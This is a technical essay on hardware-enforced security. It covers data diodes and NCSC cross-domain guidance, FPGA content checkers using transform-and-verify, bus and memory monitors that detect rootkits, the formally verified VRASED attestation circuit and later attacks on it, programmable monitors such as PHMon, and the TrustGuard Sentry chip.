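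The diode lets data flow only one way because it lacks the hardware to carry data back, so it works without storing or comparing any data. The disadvantage is that the sender never learns whether the data arrived. Ordinary network connections rely on acknowledgements, so the computers on each side of a diode need a protocol that works without them. The sender may also send important data several times, or add extra bits that the receiver can use to repair errors.

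The diode's direction should depend on what the owner wants to prevent. A power station can point it outwards, so that engineers elsewhere receive temperature readings but nobody can send commands in. A ministry can point it into its secret network, so that staff there can receive outside reports but no secrets can leave through the diode. Malware in one of those reports can't send stolen files out through the diode, though it can still delete or alter files.

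In January 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, its guidance on connecting industrial networks. American, Australian, German and other agencies contributed. The guidance warns that a diode ensures only that data flows one way. Some designs rely on software on the trusted side of the diode to make incoming content safe, and NCSC doesn't accept these as cross-domain systems. At a minimum, it expects hardware to verify the structure of untrusted content, because the software that reads the content may have flaws.

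NCSC also advises against fitting one diode in each direction and letting software on the trusted side process whatever arrives. Malware could enter through the first diode, take over the software and send secrets out through the second. The attacker would then have a two-way connection, even though both diodes were working correctly.

Diodes are still useful on their own. NCSC suggests using them to bring hard-to-inspect data, such as recordings of network traffic, into an isolated network where analysts look for attacks. A plant under attack can also cut its other connections and keep sending out readings through a diode.

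Digital signatures reduce the danger from incoming content if the receiver trusts the sender. Srinivasan and Vasu, who have filed for a patent on their design, propose an isolated AI terminal that checks a signature before processing any incoming data. An attacker with the signing key could still send a file that exploits a flaw in the terminal's software or expands until it exhausts the memory. A ministry that accepts documents from the public can't rely on signatures, because a hostile sender can sign a document as easily as anyone else.

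### The hardsec design

Macadam's hardsec paper is about the content that a diode lets through. Macadam accepts that a checker will have some errors and uses a circuit to limit the damage they can do.

The design requires a checker that uses logic that can't run programs. Engineers must be able to upgrade the checker in the field, through a management path that is separate from every path that carries data.

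A security device needs to be upgradable because otherwise a flaw lasts as long as the chip, although an attacker might also be able to change whatever engineers can. Macadam gives the example of TrustZone, a protection feature of Arm processors. Researchers found that the hardware of several chips let attackers get around it, and nobody could patch that hardware. FPGAs avoid this problem, and makers of government encryption devices had used them for years before Macadam proposed them for checking data.

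Macadam's management path can be a network because few operators want to visit every device in person to upgrade it. Macadam says that the input, output and management networks could even share cables if encryption keeps them apart, but the encryption then becomes part of the trusted computing base. If the encryption runs as software on an ordinary processor, the circuit's integrity depends on software again, so Macadam mentions additional hardware as an alternative.

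A device sold by the American company Everfox shows the same trade-off. It contains an FPGA checker called the High Speed Verifier. According to Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), changing the logic of the first version required physical access to it. The second version has a management interface protected by cryptography. The interface saves administrators a journey, but a flaw in it could expose the checker to someone without physical access. NCSC's industrial guidance says it may be appropriate to let only people who are physically present administer critical security controls. It also advises owners to manage a system from a computer they trust at least as much as that system.

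Macadam also claims that wiring keeps the functional blocks inside the FPGA separate, so an attacker who takes over one block can't bypass the next. If block A checks a message's length and block B checks its address, the message still has to pass through B even when an attacker controls A.

The claim is correct but incomplete, because B must also avoid relying on A. If A tells B how many bytes to examine, an attacker who controls A can give too small a number, and B will miss the rest of the message even though it works as designed. The iSight's camera light had a similar weakness, because it was wired correctly but its input came from the firmware. Here, the designer can avoid the problem by making B count the bytes itself. Blocks that share a memory also need protection from each other's writes. Macadam recommends repeatedly dividing each function until the blocks are very simple, which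 makes the design easier to trust even without a formal proof.

### Transforming and verifying a date

Complicated formats are much harder to check in a hardware description language than in software. Macadam therefore uses transform and verify, a method from the NCSC's "Pattern for Safely Importing Data". Software rewrites the data in a simple format, the FPGA checks it, and software on the far side restores the original format.

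Macadam's example is a date. Suppose a message contains 14-Mar-2026. To check this text directly, a circuit would need the names and lengths of the months and the rule for leap years. Instead, software on the untrusted side counts the days since 1 January 1970 and sends the result, 20,526, as a 16-bit number. If the owner accepts dates up to the end of 2099, the circuit's rule is:

- Pass = Day count ≤ 47,481

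Software on the trusted side then turns 20,526 back into 14-Mar-2026. The comparison needs no memory once all 16 bits have arrived, and an engineer can test it with all 65,536 possible numbers in less than a second. The owner could simplify the rule further by accepting every date up to 6 June 2149, the last that 16 bits can express. Every possible number would then be a valid date, and the circuit would only have to make sure that exactly 16 bits passed.

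The method puts the most dangerous job, reading a stranger's text, where a successful attack does the least harm.

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Software before the check | Change, invent or withhold dates |
| The circuit's configuration | Send anything through |
| Software after the check | Act inside the protected network |

An attacker who takes over the first piece of software can still send only dates across, but can replace 14 March with 15 March or stop all the traffic. A hostile sender could already give a false date, but this attacker can also change the dates that honest senders give. If the owner needs to detect these changes, the senders and receivers need separate protection, such as signatures that cover the date itself.

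The software that receives the checked data has to be correct, because an attacker who controls it is already inside the protected network. But it receives only 47,482 different inputs, so a tester can try every one. A small error in the circuit isn't necessarily a disaster either. If the circuit mistakenly passes 50,000, the software receives a date in 2106, which may confuse a calendar but isn't a program. A careful developer can also test the software with the forbidden numbers.

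### Images and documents

Image files are more dangerous to read than dates because most use compression, and the programs that decompress them are complicated. Software on the untrusted side can decompress the image and send a plain bitmap, consisting of the width, the height, and then three bytes of colour for each pixel. If the largest permitted image is 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the circuit checks that the dimensions are within those limits and that exactly 3 × width × height bytes follow. A 23-bit counter is enough to count the 6,220,800 bytes of the largest image, and each dimension fits in 11 bits. The circuit doesn't have to examine the colours, because every byte value is legal.

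This is still a small state machine, but it gives less assurance than the date check did. A 10 by 10 pixel picture has 2^2400 possible versions, so nobody can test the software behind the circuit on all of them. That software still handles simpler input than before, since it reads rows of colours instead of a compressed file. It can then compress the picture into a new file for the user, so the file's structure no longer comes from the sender.

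An attacker who controls the first piece of software can send any picture, including a forged order. The same limit applies to a web-browsing product from the British company Garrison. Journal of Cyber Policy describes how a separate FPGA-based machine loads a website and sends it to the user as video. Malicious code in the page doesn't reach the user's computer, but a fake login page looks just as convincing on video.

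Documents are harder to check because they contain text, tables, fonts, pictures and sometimes whole other files, and a paragraph may refer to a style that the file defines elsewhere. Everfox's device extracts the information that users need and writes it in a simple format called XDS. The FPGA verifies that the structure is valid, and a second server builds a new document from the XDS data. The software takes embedded files apart in the same way and removes whatever it can't extract. If XDS has no way to express a macro, which is a small program inside a document, then no macro can cross as a macro, even if an attacker controls the extraction software.

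The circuit needs more memory for such a format than for a bitmap. Nested tables pose the same problem as nested brackets. If the text may refer to any of 1,000 styles, the circuit needs 1,000 bits to record which ones the document has defined. A designer can avoid this by repeating the full style with each paragraph, though this makes messages longer. The designer can also leave checking the references to software on the trusted side, which must then handle references to styles that don't exist.

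NCSC's earlier principles, as Everfox lists them, required hardware to verify the structure of simple data, but let either hardware or software check that the data was valid for the program that would use it. The more a document's safety depends on a validity check done in software, the less assurance a correct circuit gives about the whole system.

A field can also hide data in a second format. The industrial guidance gives the example of base64, a way of writing any binary data in ordinary characters. A circuit that checks only the characters and the length would accept a whole program written this way. NCSC recommends decoding the field and checking its contents, so the designer also needs rules for the decoded data.

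Everfox describes the same problem in a conventional checker for PDF files. As its developers add rules for links and other unusual parts of a file, the checker becomes harder to build correctly, and eventually it may contain a flaw that an attacker can use to take it over. Transforming the file first makes the circuit's check simpler, but users lose features that the simple format leaves out. The rebuilt file also differs from the original, so the sender's digital signature no longer matches it.

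### Harmful data in a valid format

The hardware check supports the claim that the data has a valid structure, but not Everfox's broader claim that its transformation leaves data "completely free from malicious content". A valid document can still contain a false invoice or exploit the software that opens it, perhaps creating a weird machine on the trusted side.

One defence is to design the format so that every valid message is safe. Waterfall Security's *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance* gives the example of an AI system sending settings to factory machines. The message would set a drum's tilt to "low" or "high" and its temperature to 73% of the way through the safe range, instead of specifying 23.2 degrees and 352 °C. Checking the format would then also keep each setting within safe limits.

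Two settings that are each safe alone can be dangerous together or when applied in the wrong order. For example, if the drum must be at the low angle before heating starts, the monitor has to store the angle or measure it directly. Waterfall, which sells one-way gateways, admits that most plants have to use whatever protocol their suppliers provide.

Transform and verify leaves most of the complexity in software, which critics could also object to. Macadam doesn't claim otherwise, and says that replacing all software with circuits would be impractical. The objection is weaker because the program that reads the original file runs on the untrusted side, where the owner already expects attacks. This defence works well for a date, because the remaining software is tiny, but less well for documents, because the program that builds a new PDF on the trusted side is substantial.

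Checking the format of outgoing data does little to stop secrets leaking, because a secret written in plain English is a valid text file. Extracting only the useful information removes data hidden in obscure parts of a file, where a human reviewer would miss it. To find secrets in the visible text, Everfox adds software guards that search for prohibited information, and an application in which a person can review each file. NCSC's earlier principles also called for an authorised person to approve each release, and for the approval to be tied to the exact data so that nobody could substitute another file afterwards. A compromised computer could still create a covert channel by hiding information in its choice of valid values.

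Hardware development is also slow and requires specialists. Macadam suggests building a general state machine once and putting the rules for each format in a table. Engineers can then support a new format by loading a new table, provided only the management path can write to the table. Everfox instead uses the same simple format for all file types, so one circuit can check data from both PDF and JSON files.

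Engineers can also generate the checker automatically. In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, published by the US defence research agency DARPA, Bratus recommends generating validation code from a machine-readable description of the data and choosing formats that are simple to read. Cliche, Brock and colleagues took a similar approach to hardware in *Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays*. They started from a formal grammar for JSON and used a pushdown automaton, a state machine that records open brackets on a stack. Design tools then turned this into an FPGA circuit. A second circuit controls which virtual machines may use the link.

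They reported up to seven times the throughput of ordinary network software for short messages, and up to four times for longer ones. This suggests that hardware checking doesn't have to be slow, though the comparison was with a network connection, not another validator. Three of the five authors work for the company Web Sensing. They call the validator "formally verifiable", which is a weaker claim than saying they have verified it.

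Their FPGA shares a chip with the processors whose transfers it controls. On chips of this type, the processors normally load the FPGA's configuration when the system starts. A designer who wants Macadam's separate management path would therefore have to prevent malicious software on those processors from loading a configuration.

Operators also learn little about attacks from simple circuits. The High Speed Verifier keeps no log. When it receives invalid data, it drops the stream, and the servers on either side record a problem. An attacker who controls the server on the untrusted side may be able to suppress that server's record, leaving investigators with only the one from the trusted side.

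### Who has tested these devices

Much of the case for hardsec comes from companies that sell it. Macadam's paper appeared on the website of Deep Secure, a vendor of cross-domain products. The article about Garrison's browser relies on a co-founder, who calls a processor "a fundamentally insecure design". It also describes an FPGA as "impenetrable" if reprogramming requires physical access, although restricting access doesn't remove errors in the circuit. These commercial ties don't make Macadam's argument wrong, and readers can check its logic for themselves, though they can't check a product in the same way.

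Daughety and colleagues, some of whom worked for the US Air Force, complained that the specifications and evaluation results of existing cross-domain systems were not available for independent verification. They also repeated an older criticism that evaluators under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, examine the paperwork rather than the product.

American policy has nevertheless encouraged hardware. The National Security Agency's "Raise the Bar" programme sets requirements for cross-domain systems. BAE Systems' *Cloud burst securing data cross domains* reported that all such systems in the Defense Department were due to comply by the end of 2020, and described a clear shift from software on ordinary servers towards FPGAs. BAE sells cross-domain systems too. Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions* says these systems need independent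 and laboratory-based assessment, but a customer who sees only the result has to trust the assessors.

Britain developed its earlier principles through pilots with companies and test laboratories. UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security* explains that there were 13, each describing protection against a type of attack, and that assessors should measure a system against all of them for a particular use. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) reported that NCSC replaced them in spring 2026 with six new principles for new designs. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the older principles will remain part of NCSC's product assurance for some time, but NCSC is phasing out its original patterns for importing and exporting data. Macadam took transform and verify from one of these patterns.

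The change doesn't mean NCSC has rejected hardware checks, which its industrial guidance had called for only months earlier. The new approach treats a transfer as a pipeline of functions that gradually build confidence in the data. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) says that cross-domain protection is "not just a single appliance" placed between two networks to eliminate risk. The approach is meant for organisations whose attackers can find or buy unknown flaws and combine several of them. Such an attacker might use one flaw to take over the extraction software and then look for another in the software behind the circuit.

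Recent products combine several parts in this way. OPSWAT's *Sending Logs, Alerts, and Telemetry Through a Data Diode* describes a system for a customer with classified networks, in which optical diodes form the base and other products add checks. Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection* describes software that transforms files, FPGAs that verify them, and one-way hardware that removes and rebuilds the headers of network messages. Both accounts come from the sellers. According to techUK's *Cross domain* (2026), the British trade association and NCSC were due to discuss in October 2026 how critical infrastructure and other industries could use the same techniques.

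Some outside testing takes place. NCC Group's *Strengthening cross-domain product assurance to support Acubed IT’s entry into international markets* (2026) reports that a platform from the British company Acubed IT met NCSC's expectations for resilience testing. NCC Group is a security testing firm, so this is better evidence than a brochure, but it is a case study of a satisfied customer, not a full test report. The Australian Signals Directorate, in *Introduction to high assurance principles* (2026), asks developers for regular, independent and evidence-based assessments of whether their security functions work. Even expert assessors have to use judgement. An NCSC blog post on security architecture describes estimating how hard a flaw would be to find and exploit as "more an art than science".

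Daughety and colleagues propose replacing secret evaluations with mathematical proof. Their cross-domain system runs on seL4, a small operating system kernel with important proven properties, including that its code matches its specification. The system uses ordinary hardware, so it could run in a cloud data centre, where customers can't install a special box. It is a serious alternative to Macadam's approach because the kernel can keep the programs on each side apart even if one has a flaw.

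The claim that formally proven trustworthiness "cannot be broken" is too strong. The proofs of the seL4 kernel assume that the processor has no flaws like Meltdown and Spectre, and they don't cover a guard program that runs on top of the kernel. An FPGA checker doesn't depend on a processor for the check itself, but its owner still has to trust the chip, the design tools, the management path and the software that rebuilds each file on the trusted side.

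## Circuits that watch a computer's memory and processor signals

A guard between two networks checks only what crosses from one to the other. If malicious software is already running on a computer, a monitor has to inspect that computer's memory or processor signals. The Applied Physics Laboratory's 2000 plan left this inspection to software on the same PC. Later researchers moved it out of reach of the computer's software. Their designs range from a complete second computer on a plug-in card to a few gates that can only restart a microcontroller.

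### From polling memory to reading the bus

The early designs were meant to find rootkits, which are software that intruders install to stay hidden after taking over a computer. The more sophisticated rootkits alter the kernel, the core of the operating system, so that it leaves the intruder's programs and files out of every list. A scanner on the same computer gets its information from that kernel, so it can't find them.

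*Copilot* (Petroni, Fraser and colleagues, 2004) put the scanner on a card with its own processor. The card read the computer's memory through direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read or write memory without involving the main processor. Every 30 seconds, it calculated hashes, which are short fingerprints of data, for the kernel's instructions and for the table that directs programs' requests to kernel functions. It then compared them with hashes taken when the kernel was presumably clean. The card reported any differences to an administrator over a separate cable, because an intruder could have blocked a report sent through the computer.

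Copilot detected all 12 rootkits in the test within 30 seconds of their installation, although only six were complete tools and the others each demonstrated a single technique. Running checks every 30 seconds reduced a web server's throughput by 0.84%. The loss rose to 13.5% when Copilot ran continuously, probably because the card and the rest of the computer competed for the same memory and connections.

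Software on the card made every decision, so Copilot was a programmable monitor, and its protection came from being on a card separate from the main processor. The card still had to interpret data that an intruder could have written, so an error in its software might have exposed it to attack. Copilot also couldn't pause the main processor. An administrator had to decide whether each change came from a rootkit or from something harmless, such as a new driver. Because Copilot checked memory at intervals, it could miss a change that an attacker reversed before the next check.

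South Korean researchers introduced Vigilare in 2012 to address the problem of short-lived changes. Moon (2017) describes in *Hardware Techniques against Memory Corruption Attacks* how it taps the bus, the shared set of wires that connects the processor to the memory. A circuit called the Snooper copies the traffic and discards everything irrelevant. A small separate processor, the Verifier, runs software that examines what remains. The filter had to be a circuit because the bus could carry a four-byte address and four bytes of data on every clock cycle, too much for an ordinary 32-bit processor to examine in that time.

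Some memory, such as the part that holds the kernel's instructions, should never change while the computer runs, so Vigilare treated any write to those addresses as an attack. In tests, it detected every short-lived change to this memory without slowing the computer. For comparison, the researchers built a monitor that took a snapshot every 50 milliseconds. It missed some of the changes and cut performance on a memory benchmark by an average of 17.5%. A later version of Vigilare could also prevent lasting damage to the memory, but it added a small delay that overlapping memory accesses mostly hid.

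Much of a kernel's memory changes often for legitimate reasons, so the address of a write alone is not enough to tell whether the write is malicious. *KI-Mon* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2013) added a second filter that compares the written value with a short list of permitted ones. The prototype had registers for eight regions of memory and six permitted values for each. Suppose a location should always hold the address of one of three known functions for reading files. If a rootkit writes the address of its own function there, the circuit detects that the value is not on the list.

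Other changes are suspicious only in context. When the kernel removes an extension, or module, from its list of loaded modules, an administrator may have unloaded it, or a rootkit may be hiding. KI-Mon's circuit reports each newly loaded module, and software on a separate processor then takes the module's fingerprint. After 30 milliseconds the software checks the kernel's list. If the module is missing from the list but its code is still in memory, the software classifies it as hidden.

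KI-Mon detected both of these rootkit techniques. Its processor had to act only when the circuit reported an event, so it did about a millionth of the work that polling would require. A polling monitor reduced the watched computer's memory bandwidth by more than 20% when it checked more than once a millisecond. These figures come from an FPGA prototype with a 50-megahertz processor and 64 megabytes of memory.

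The gates in KI-Mon's filters are fixed, but the monitor's own software loads the addresses and permitted values and can change them at any time. The filters' security therefore depends on that software and on keeping the watched computer from accessing it. An attacker can also mislead any monitor that sees only part of the machine's state, however good the monitor's circuit is.

### Guarding a key with a reset

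VRASED, from 2019, lets a remote owner check whether malware has altered a cheap device. It consists of four small state machines and a short piece of trusted software, with no second processor. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation*, built it around the MSP430, a 16-bit Texas Instruments microcontroller used in utility meters, cars and household devices. The chip can address about 64 kilobytes of memory, which is too little for antivirus software.

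The owner's computer sends the device a fresh random number, called a challenge. The device then calculates an answer from the challenge, a secret key and the contents of its own memory:

- Answer = HMAC(KDF(Key, Challenge), Memory)

The function KDF derives a one-time key from the secret key and the challenge. HMAC uses the one-time key to calculate a code that nobody can feasibly forge without that key. The owner's computer has the same secret key and the expected memory contents, so it can calculate the right answer and compare it with the one it receives. An old answer is useless because the challenge is different each time.

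Malware that could read the key could calculate the answer for a clean memory and send that instead. VRASED is designed for an attacker who controls all the device's ordinary software, so software alone can't protect the key. It stores the key in read-only memory, along with the trusted code that calculates the answer, so no program can change either. Its circuit allows only the trusted code to use the key.

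The circuit reads seven signals from the microcontroller. One is the program counter, which holds the address of the instruction the processor is executing. Another shows whether there has been an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor leave its current task to deal with something else. Three more show which memory address the processor is accessing and whether it is reading or writing, and the last two show whether a DMA device is active and which address it is using. On a 16-bit chip, these signals take 52 wires. The circuit's only output is a wire that resets the whole microcontroller.

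| State machine | The device resets if | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Key access | Other code reads the key | 0.02 s |
| Entry and exit | The trusted code starts anywhere but its first instruction, ends anywhere but its last, or receives an interrupt | 0.05 s |
| Private memory | Other code touches the trusted code's working memory, or the trusted code writes anywhere except there and in the area for the answer | 0.03 s |
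| DMA | A device reaches the key or the working memory, or uses DMA at all while the trusted code runs | 0.04 s |

The rule for key access, in words, is that whenever code outside the trusted region reads from the key's addresses, the reset signal is on. The designers wrote it in linear temporal logic, a notation that adds time to ordinary logic:

- **G** { ¬(PC ∈ CR) ∧ R_en ∧ (D_addr ∈ KR) → reset }

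Here PC is the program counter, CR is the region that holds the trusted code, and KR is the region that holds the key. R_en is 1 during a read, and D_addr is the address. ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". **G** stands for "globally", so the condition in brackets must hold at every step of every run. Other rules use **X**, which means "at the next step", to compare the program counter with its next value.

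The state machine for this rule has two states, Run and Reset. It stays in Run until a forbidden read occurs, then turns on the reset signal and moves to Reset. It returns to Run when the program counter is back at zero. Detecting a forbidden read needs no memory, because the current values of the seven signals are enough to identify one. The one stored bit keeps the reset going after the forbidden read has disappeared from the wires. Resetting the microcontroller takes several clock cycles, and if the signal ended too early, part of the key might remain in the processor's registers for other software to find.

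The state machine for entry and exit needs five states. It starts in "outside", moves to "first" when the processor reaches the first instruction of the trusted code, then to "middle", then to "last", and back to "outside". Any other route leads to Reset, as does an interrupt in any of the three inside states. Without this machine, malware might jump past the beginning of the trusted code and run a fragment of it to misuse the key. An interrupt could also expose half-finished calculations or give malware time to move to memory that the code had already checked.

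### How the model checker verified it

These are all safety properties, so a monitor that can only stop the machine can enforce them. To show that the circuit does so, the researchers used NuSMV, a model checker, which is a program that checks whether a state machine obeys a rule in every state it can reach. It starts with the possible initial states, adds every state that some input can lead to, and repeats this until it finds no new ones. If the rule fails in any of them, the checker produces a sequence of steps that breaks the rule.

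For the key rule, the program counter, the address and the read signal make 33 wires. With two states, that is about 17 billion cases, which would take half an hour to test at 10 million a second. NuSMV needed 0.02 seconds because it represents large sets of cases with logical formulas instead of testing them one by one. A designer could easily forget some of these cases, such as a forbidden read in the same cycle in which the program counter returns to zero. A machine that simply turned off the reset at that moment would break the rule.

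The researchers wrote each machine first in NuSMV's language, for an early check, and then in Verilog. They joined the four machines with an OR gate, so that any of them can reset the device. A tool translated the Verilog back into NuSMV's language, and the checker verified all ten rules for the complete circuit in 0.28 seconds, using less than 14 megabytes of memory. Automatic translation avoids the risk that a description written by hand could differ slightly from the circuit, so that the proof would apply to a different design. The proof doesn't cover the later step in which design tools turn Verilog into hardware.

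The ten rules about resets don't by themselves prove that malware can't fake an answer, because the trusted code also has to calculate the HMAC correctly. The researchers therefore took the HMAC code from HACL*, a cryptographic library that others had already verified. They then used a theorem prover to show that the rules and the properties of the code together imply that the answer reflects the whole checked memory as it was when the calculation began, and that malware has only a negligible chance of producing a valid answer for contents that the memory doesn't hold.

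The proof rests on seven assumptions. Five are about the microcontroller, including that the program counter always points to the instruction being executed and that a completed reset clears all registers. The other two are that the compiler translates the HMAC code faithfully and that it cleans up the registers it uses. The researchers did not try to prove that the processor follows its specification, and a running monitor could test that only by re-checking every instruction. They also excluded attackers who can physically tamper with the chip.

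The circuit added little to an MSP430 that the team implemented on an FPGA:

| FPGA resource | Without VRASED | With VRASED | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tables (logic) | 1,842 | 1,964 | 6.6% |
| Registers (stored bits) | 684 | 721 | 5.4% |
| Logic cells overall | 3,044 | 3,237 | 6.3% |

The trusted code also takes up about 4.5 kilobytes of read-only memory, and its private working area takes up another 2.3 kilobytes. At 8 megahertz, checking 4 kilobytes takes 0.45 seconds. The device has to switch off interrupts during the check because any interrupt would reset it. Switching them off could be a serious drawback for a device that controls a motor or a pump.

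The researchers compared VRASED with Sancus, an earlier design for the same microcontroller that calculates the answer entirely in hardware. Sancus adds 12 times as many lookup tables and 22 times as many registers as VRASED, but takes only about a third of the time. *CASU* (2022) likewise describes Sancus as very fast but needing significantly more hardware. VRASED needs less hardware because the processor does the long calculation and the circuit only protects that calculation.

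### Making a routine run

VRASED can't make an infected device answer. Malware can ignore the challenge or reset the device at any time, though it could already reset an ordinary microcontroller by causing a software fault. The owner learns only that no valid answer has arrived. Several later designs build on VRASED. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (2019) introduced APEX, which lets a device prove that it has run a particular piece of code, although malware can still prevent that code from starting. *CASU* uses VRASED to check a software update before installing it.

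*GAROTA* (2021) aims to guarantee that a routine starts when a chosen event occurs. It is meant for safety-critical work on the smallest microcontrollers, which can't support the more elaborate protections of larger processors. The owner chooses the routine and the event that triggers it, such as a sensor reading, a network message or a timer. For example, an interrupt from a temperature sensor might trigger a routine that turns off a heater. Malware could try to disable interrupts, redirect this one to another address, overwrite the routine, or stop it halfway.

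GAROTA treats each of these as a violation and resets the device, much as VRASED does. Unlike VRASED, it runs the protected routine first after a reset. The routine therefore starts even if malware interferes with the interrupt that normally triggers it, because the interference causes a reset. Malware that keeps causing resets can prevent the device from doing its ordinary work, but the heater stays off.

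This gets round a limit of Schneider's monitors, which can only halt a program and so can't make a seller deliver after being paid. A reset also halts the program, but a microcontroller always runs something after a reset, and GAROTA fixes in advance what that is. In Ligatti's terms, the monitor can insert an action, but only one, and that action has to make sense at any moment. Turning off a heater nearly always does, but opening a valve or moving a robot's arm might be dangerous if malware could trigger it at will by provoking a reset.

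The guarantee also doesn't cover every failure. The routine is software, so an error in it could leave the heater on even if the circuit worked correctly. If the sensor reports a false temperature, the trigger never occurs. The device needs power too, so an owner with an unreliable supply still needs a heater that turns off when the power fails.

### Flaws in proven designs

The proof for VRASED is about a model of the microcontroller. In *Mind the Gap*, Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens (2022) examined whether the real designs of VRASED and Sancus_V behaved like their models. Sancus_V, which Van Bulck and Piessens had helped design, extends Sancus with a proven method for safely interrupting protected code. They found numerous attacks, each of which broke a proven property.

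They traced the flaws to three causes. Sometimes the implementation didn't match the model, in some cases because of a simple programming error. Sometimes the model left out something a real attacker could do. One attack, for example, used DMA as a side channel, meaning that it inferred secret information from how the hardware behaved. And sometimes the reasoning in the proof was wrong.

VRASED's key rule shows how such an omission could happen, because it refers only to the address that the processor is reading. A circuit that enforced only this rule would pass the model checker, but a DMA device could still read the key because its accesses travel on other wires. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues knew about DMA and added separate rules for it, but their method gives designers no way to find out whether other routes exist. Testing every input of the finished circuit wouldn't reveal one either,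 because the circuit has no input for a signal that its designers left out. The firmware on the iSight camera defeated a correctly wired light in much the same way.

Formal modelling had revealed a similar flaw a few years earlier. SMART, the design on which VRASED improved, assumed that interrupts were off as soon as the software asked the processor to disable them. There was actually a short delay, during which an attacker might have obtained the secret key. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues discovered this while trying to state precisely what a secure design requires. VRASED's circuit resets the device at any interrupt during the trusted code, whatever the software has requested. Attacks on VRASED later revealed other wrong assumptions about the hardware.

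Bognar and colleagues published their attacks as code that runs on simulations accurate to each clock cycle, so other researchers can repeat them. They also supplied patches where possible, but described these as ad hoc. The patches fix the flaws the team found but don't address the reasons the designers missed them, so other flaws may remain. A design that relies on an earlier proof also inherits its wrong assumptions, unless the designers find and correct them. The team warned that the problems might extend to RATA, APEX and PURE, which reuse VRASED's circuit and rely on its security arguments. It had tested most of the attacks only on VRASED itself, but demonstrated one on APEX.

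Bognar and colleagues could do all of this because the designers had published their source code. A buyer of a closed product with a similar proof could not make the comparison.

In the later paper *Exceptions Prove the Rule*, Busi, Degano and colleagues, including some of Sancus_V's designers, investigated side channels that remained in provably secure interrupt handling on small microcontrollers and set out to remove them.

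*Wait a Cycle* (Van Dijck, Bognar and Van Bulck, 2025) shows that variations in how long cryptographic calculations take on small protected microcontrollers can undermine the cryptography. Earlier analyses had commonly ignored timing because they assumed that such simple chips were less prone to revealing variations. VRASED's designers had considered part of this problem and chose HMAC code that never takes a different path depending on the key. However, this is a property of the source code, and the proof assumes that the compiler preserves the code's behaviour.

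Commercial chips have similar weaknesses. In *Intellectual Property Exposure*, Bognar, Magnus and colleagues (2024) studied a feature of Texas Instruments' own MSP430 chips meant to shield a region of code and data from other software. They found several fundamental shortcomings in the hardware and proposed changes to it.

### The case for a programmable monitor

VRASED's patches were easy to apply because the design existed as source code for simulators and FPGAs. A manufacturer could not have patched the same circuit in a million finished meters. The FPGAs that Macadam proposes for network guards could be patched, but one in each meter would probably cost far more than the microcontroller it protected.

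In *PHMon*, Delshadtehrani, Canakci and colleagues (2020) describe the development of dedicated security hardware as imperfect, slow and expensive, and propose a monitor that software can adapt as threats change. Their example is Intel's MPX, a set of processor features for catching programs that read or write outside the memory meant for a piece of data. Research on the idea went back to 1994. Intel announced MPX in 2013 and released it in 2015, and by 2018 and 2019 it was already being abandoned.

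PHMon sits beside a processor and receives a record of the instructions the processor executes. Software loads the monitor with patterns to look for and actions to take when it finds one, so the same hardware can enforce different rules or help programmers find errors.

The monitor can act as a shadow stack. When a program calls a function, it stores the address it should return to, and attackers often try to overwrite that address. The monitor keeps a second copy and compares the two when the function returns. Calls and returns nest like brackets, so the monitor must store one address for every function that has not yet finished. A fixed circuit could do the same job, but it couldn't later switch to watching for something else.

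Delshadtehrani and colleagues report that a version of PHMon designed for manufacture as a chip increases power consumption by 5% and area by 13.5%. VRASED's increase of about 6% is for a different processor and comes from an FPGA, so comparing the percentages gives little indication of which monitor adds less overhead.

The main drawback of flexible rules is that they make a monitor harder to verify. NuSMV could check VRASED's circuit completely because the circuit's rules are part of its wiring. A proof about PHMon's hardware would show only that it applies whatever rules it receives, and someone would have to verify each new set of rules separately. The software that loads the rules also becomes part of the trusted computing base. If that software is the operating system, an attacker who takes over the kernel may be able to switch off the monitor, and Copilot was designed to survive exactly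 that kind of attack. A protected management path would help, but a monitor that handles different rules for each program has to accept changes too often for a technician to approve each one with a physical key.

MPX shows that a company can spend years putting the wrong mechanism into silicon, but it doesn't show that a programmable monitor would have done the job better. Flexibility is of little use for a rule that nobody expects to change, such as "only this code may read this key". The argument for PHMon is much stronger on a general-purpose processor, where programs change often and attackers adapt to each new defence.

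## The Sentry, a chip that checks a processor's output

VRASED protects a key from malicious software, but its proof assumes that the processor works correctly. A design error can break that assumption, and so can a hardware Trojan, a harmful circuit that someone adds during design or manufacture. According to *Architectural Support for Containment-based Security* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019), if a processor multiplies just one pair of 64-bit numbers wrongly, an attacker who knows the pair can break any RSA key the processor uses by sending it a single chosen message. A tester can't find the error by trying every pair, because there are 2^128 of them.

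TrustGuard, a Princeton University design, doesn't rely on the processor being correct. A small separate chip, the Sentry, is the only connection between the computer and the outside world. It releases output only if the output came from correctly running signed software, meaning programs that a trusted authority has approved with a digital signature. A faulty processor may still calculate wrong answers, and malware may still read secrets in memory, but the Sentry stops both the answers and the secrets from leaving the computer. The designers call this containment, and argue that irreparable harm generally requires communication with the outside, and that checking what leaves a computer is more practical than checking everything that happens inside.

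### DIVA, a checker on the processor chip

The Sentry's forerunner dates from 1999. Austin, in *DIVA*, wanted to protect processors from design mistakes and stray radiation, not from attackers. An error in the Pentium's division circuit had cost Intel an estimated $475 million in replacements, and testing could not rule out more such errors. Austin calculated that even a processor with 32 registers, two 8-kilobyte caches and 300 pins has at least 2^132,396 starting states. (A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data.)

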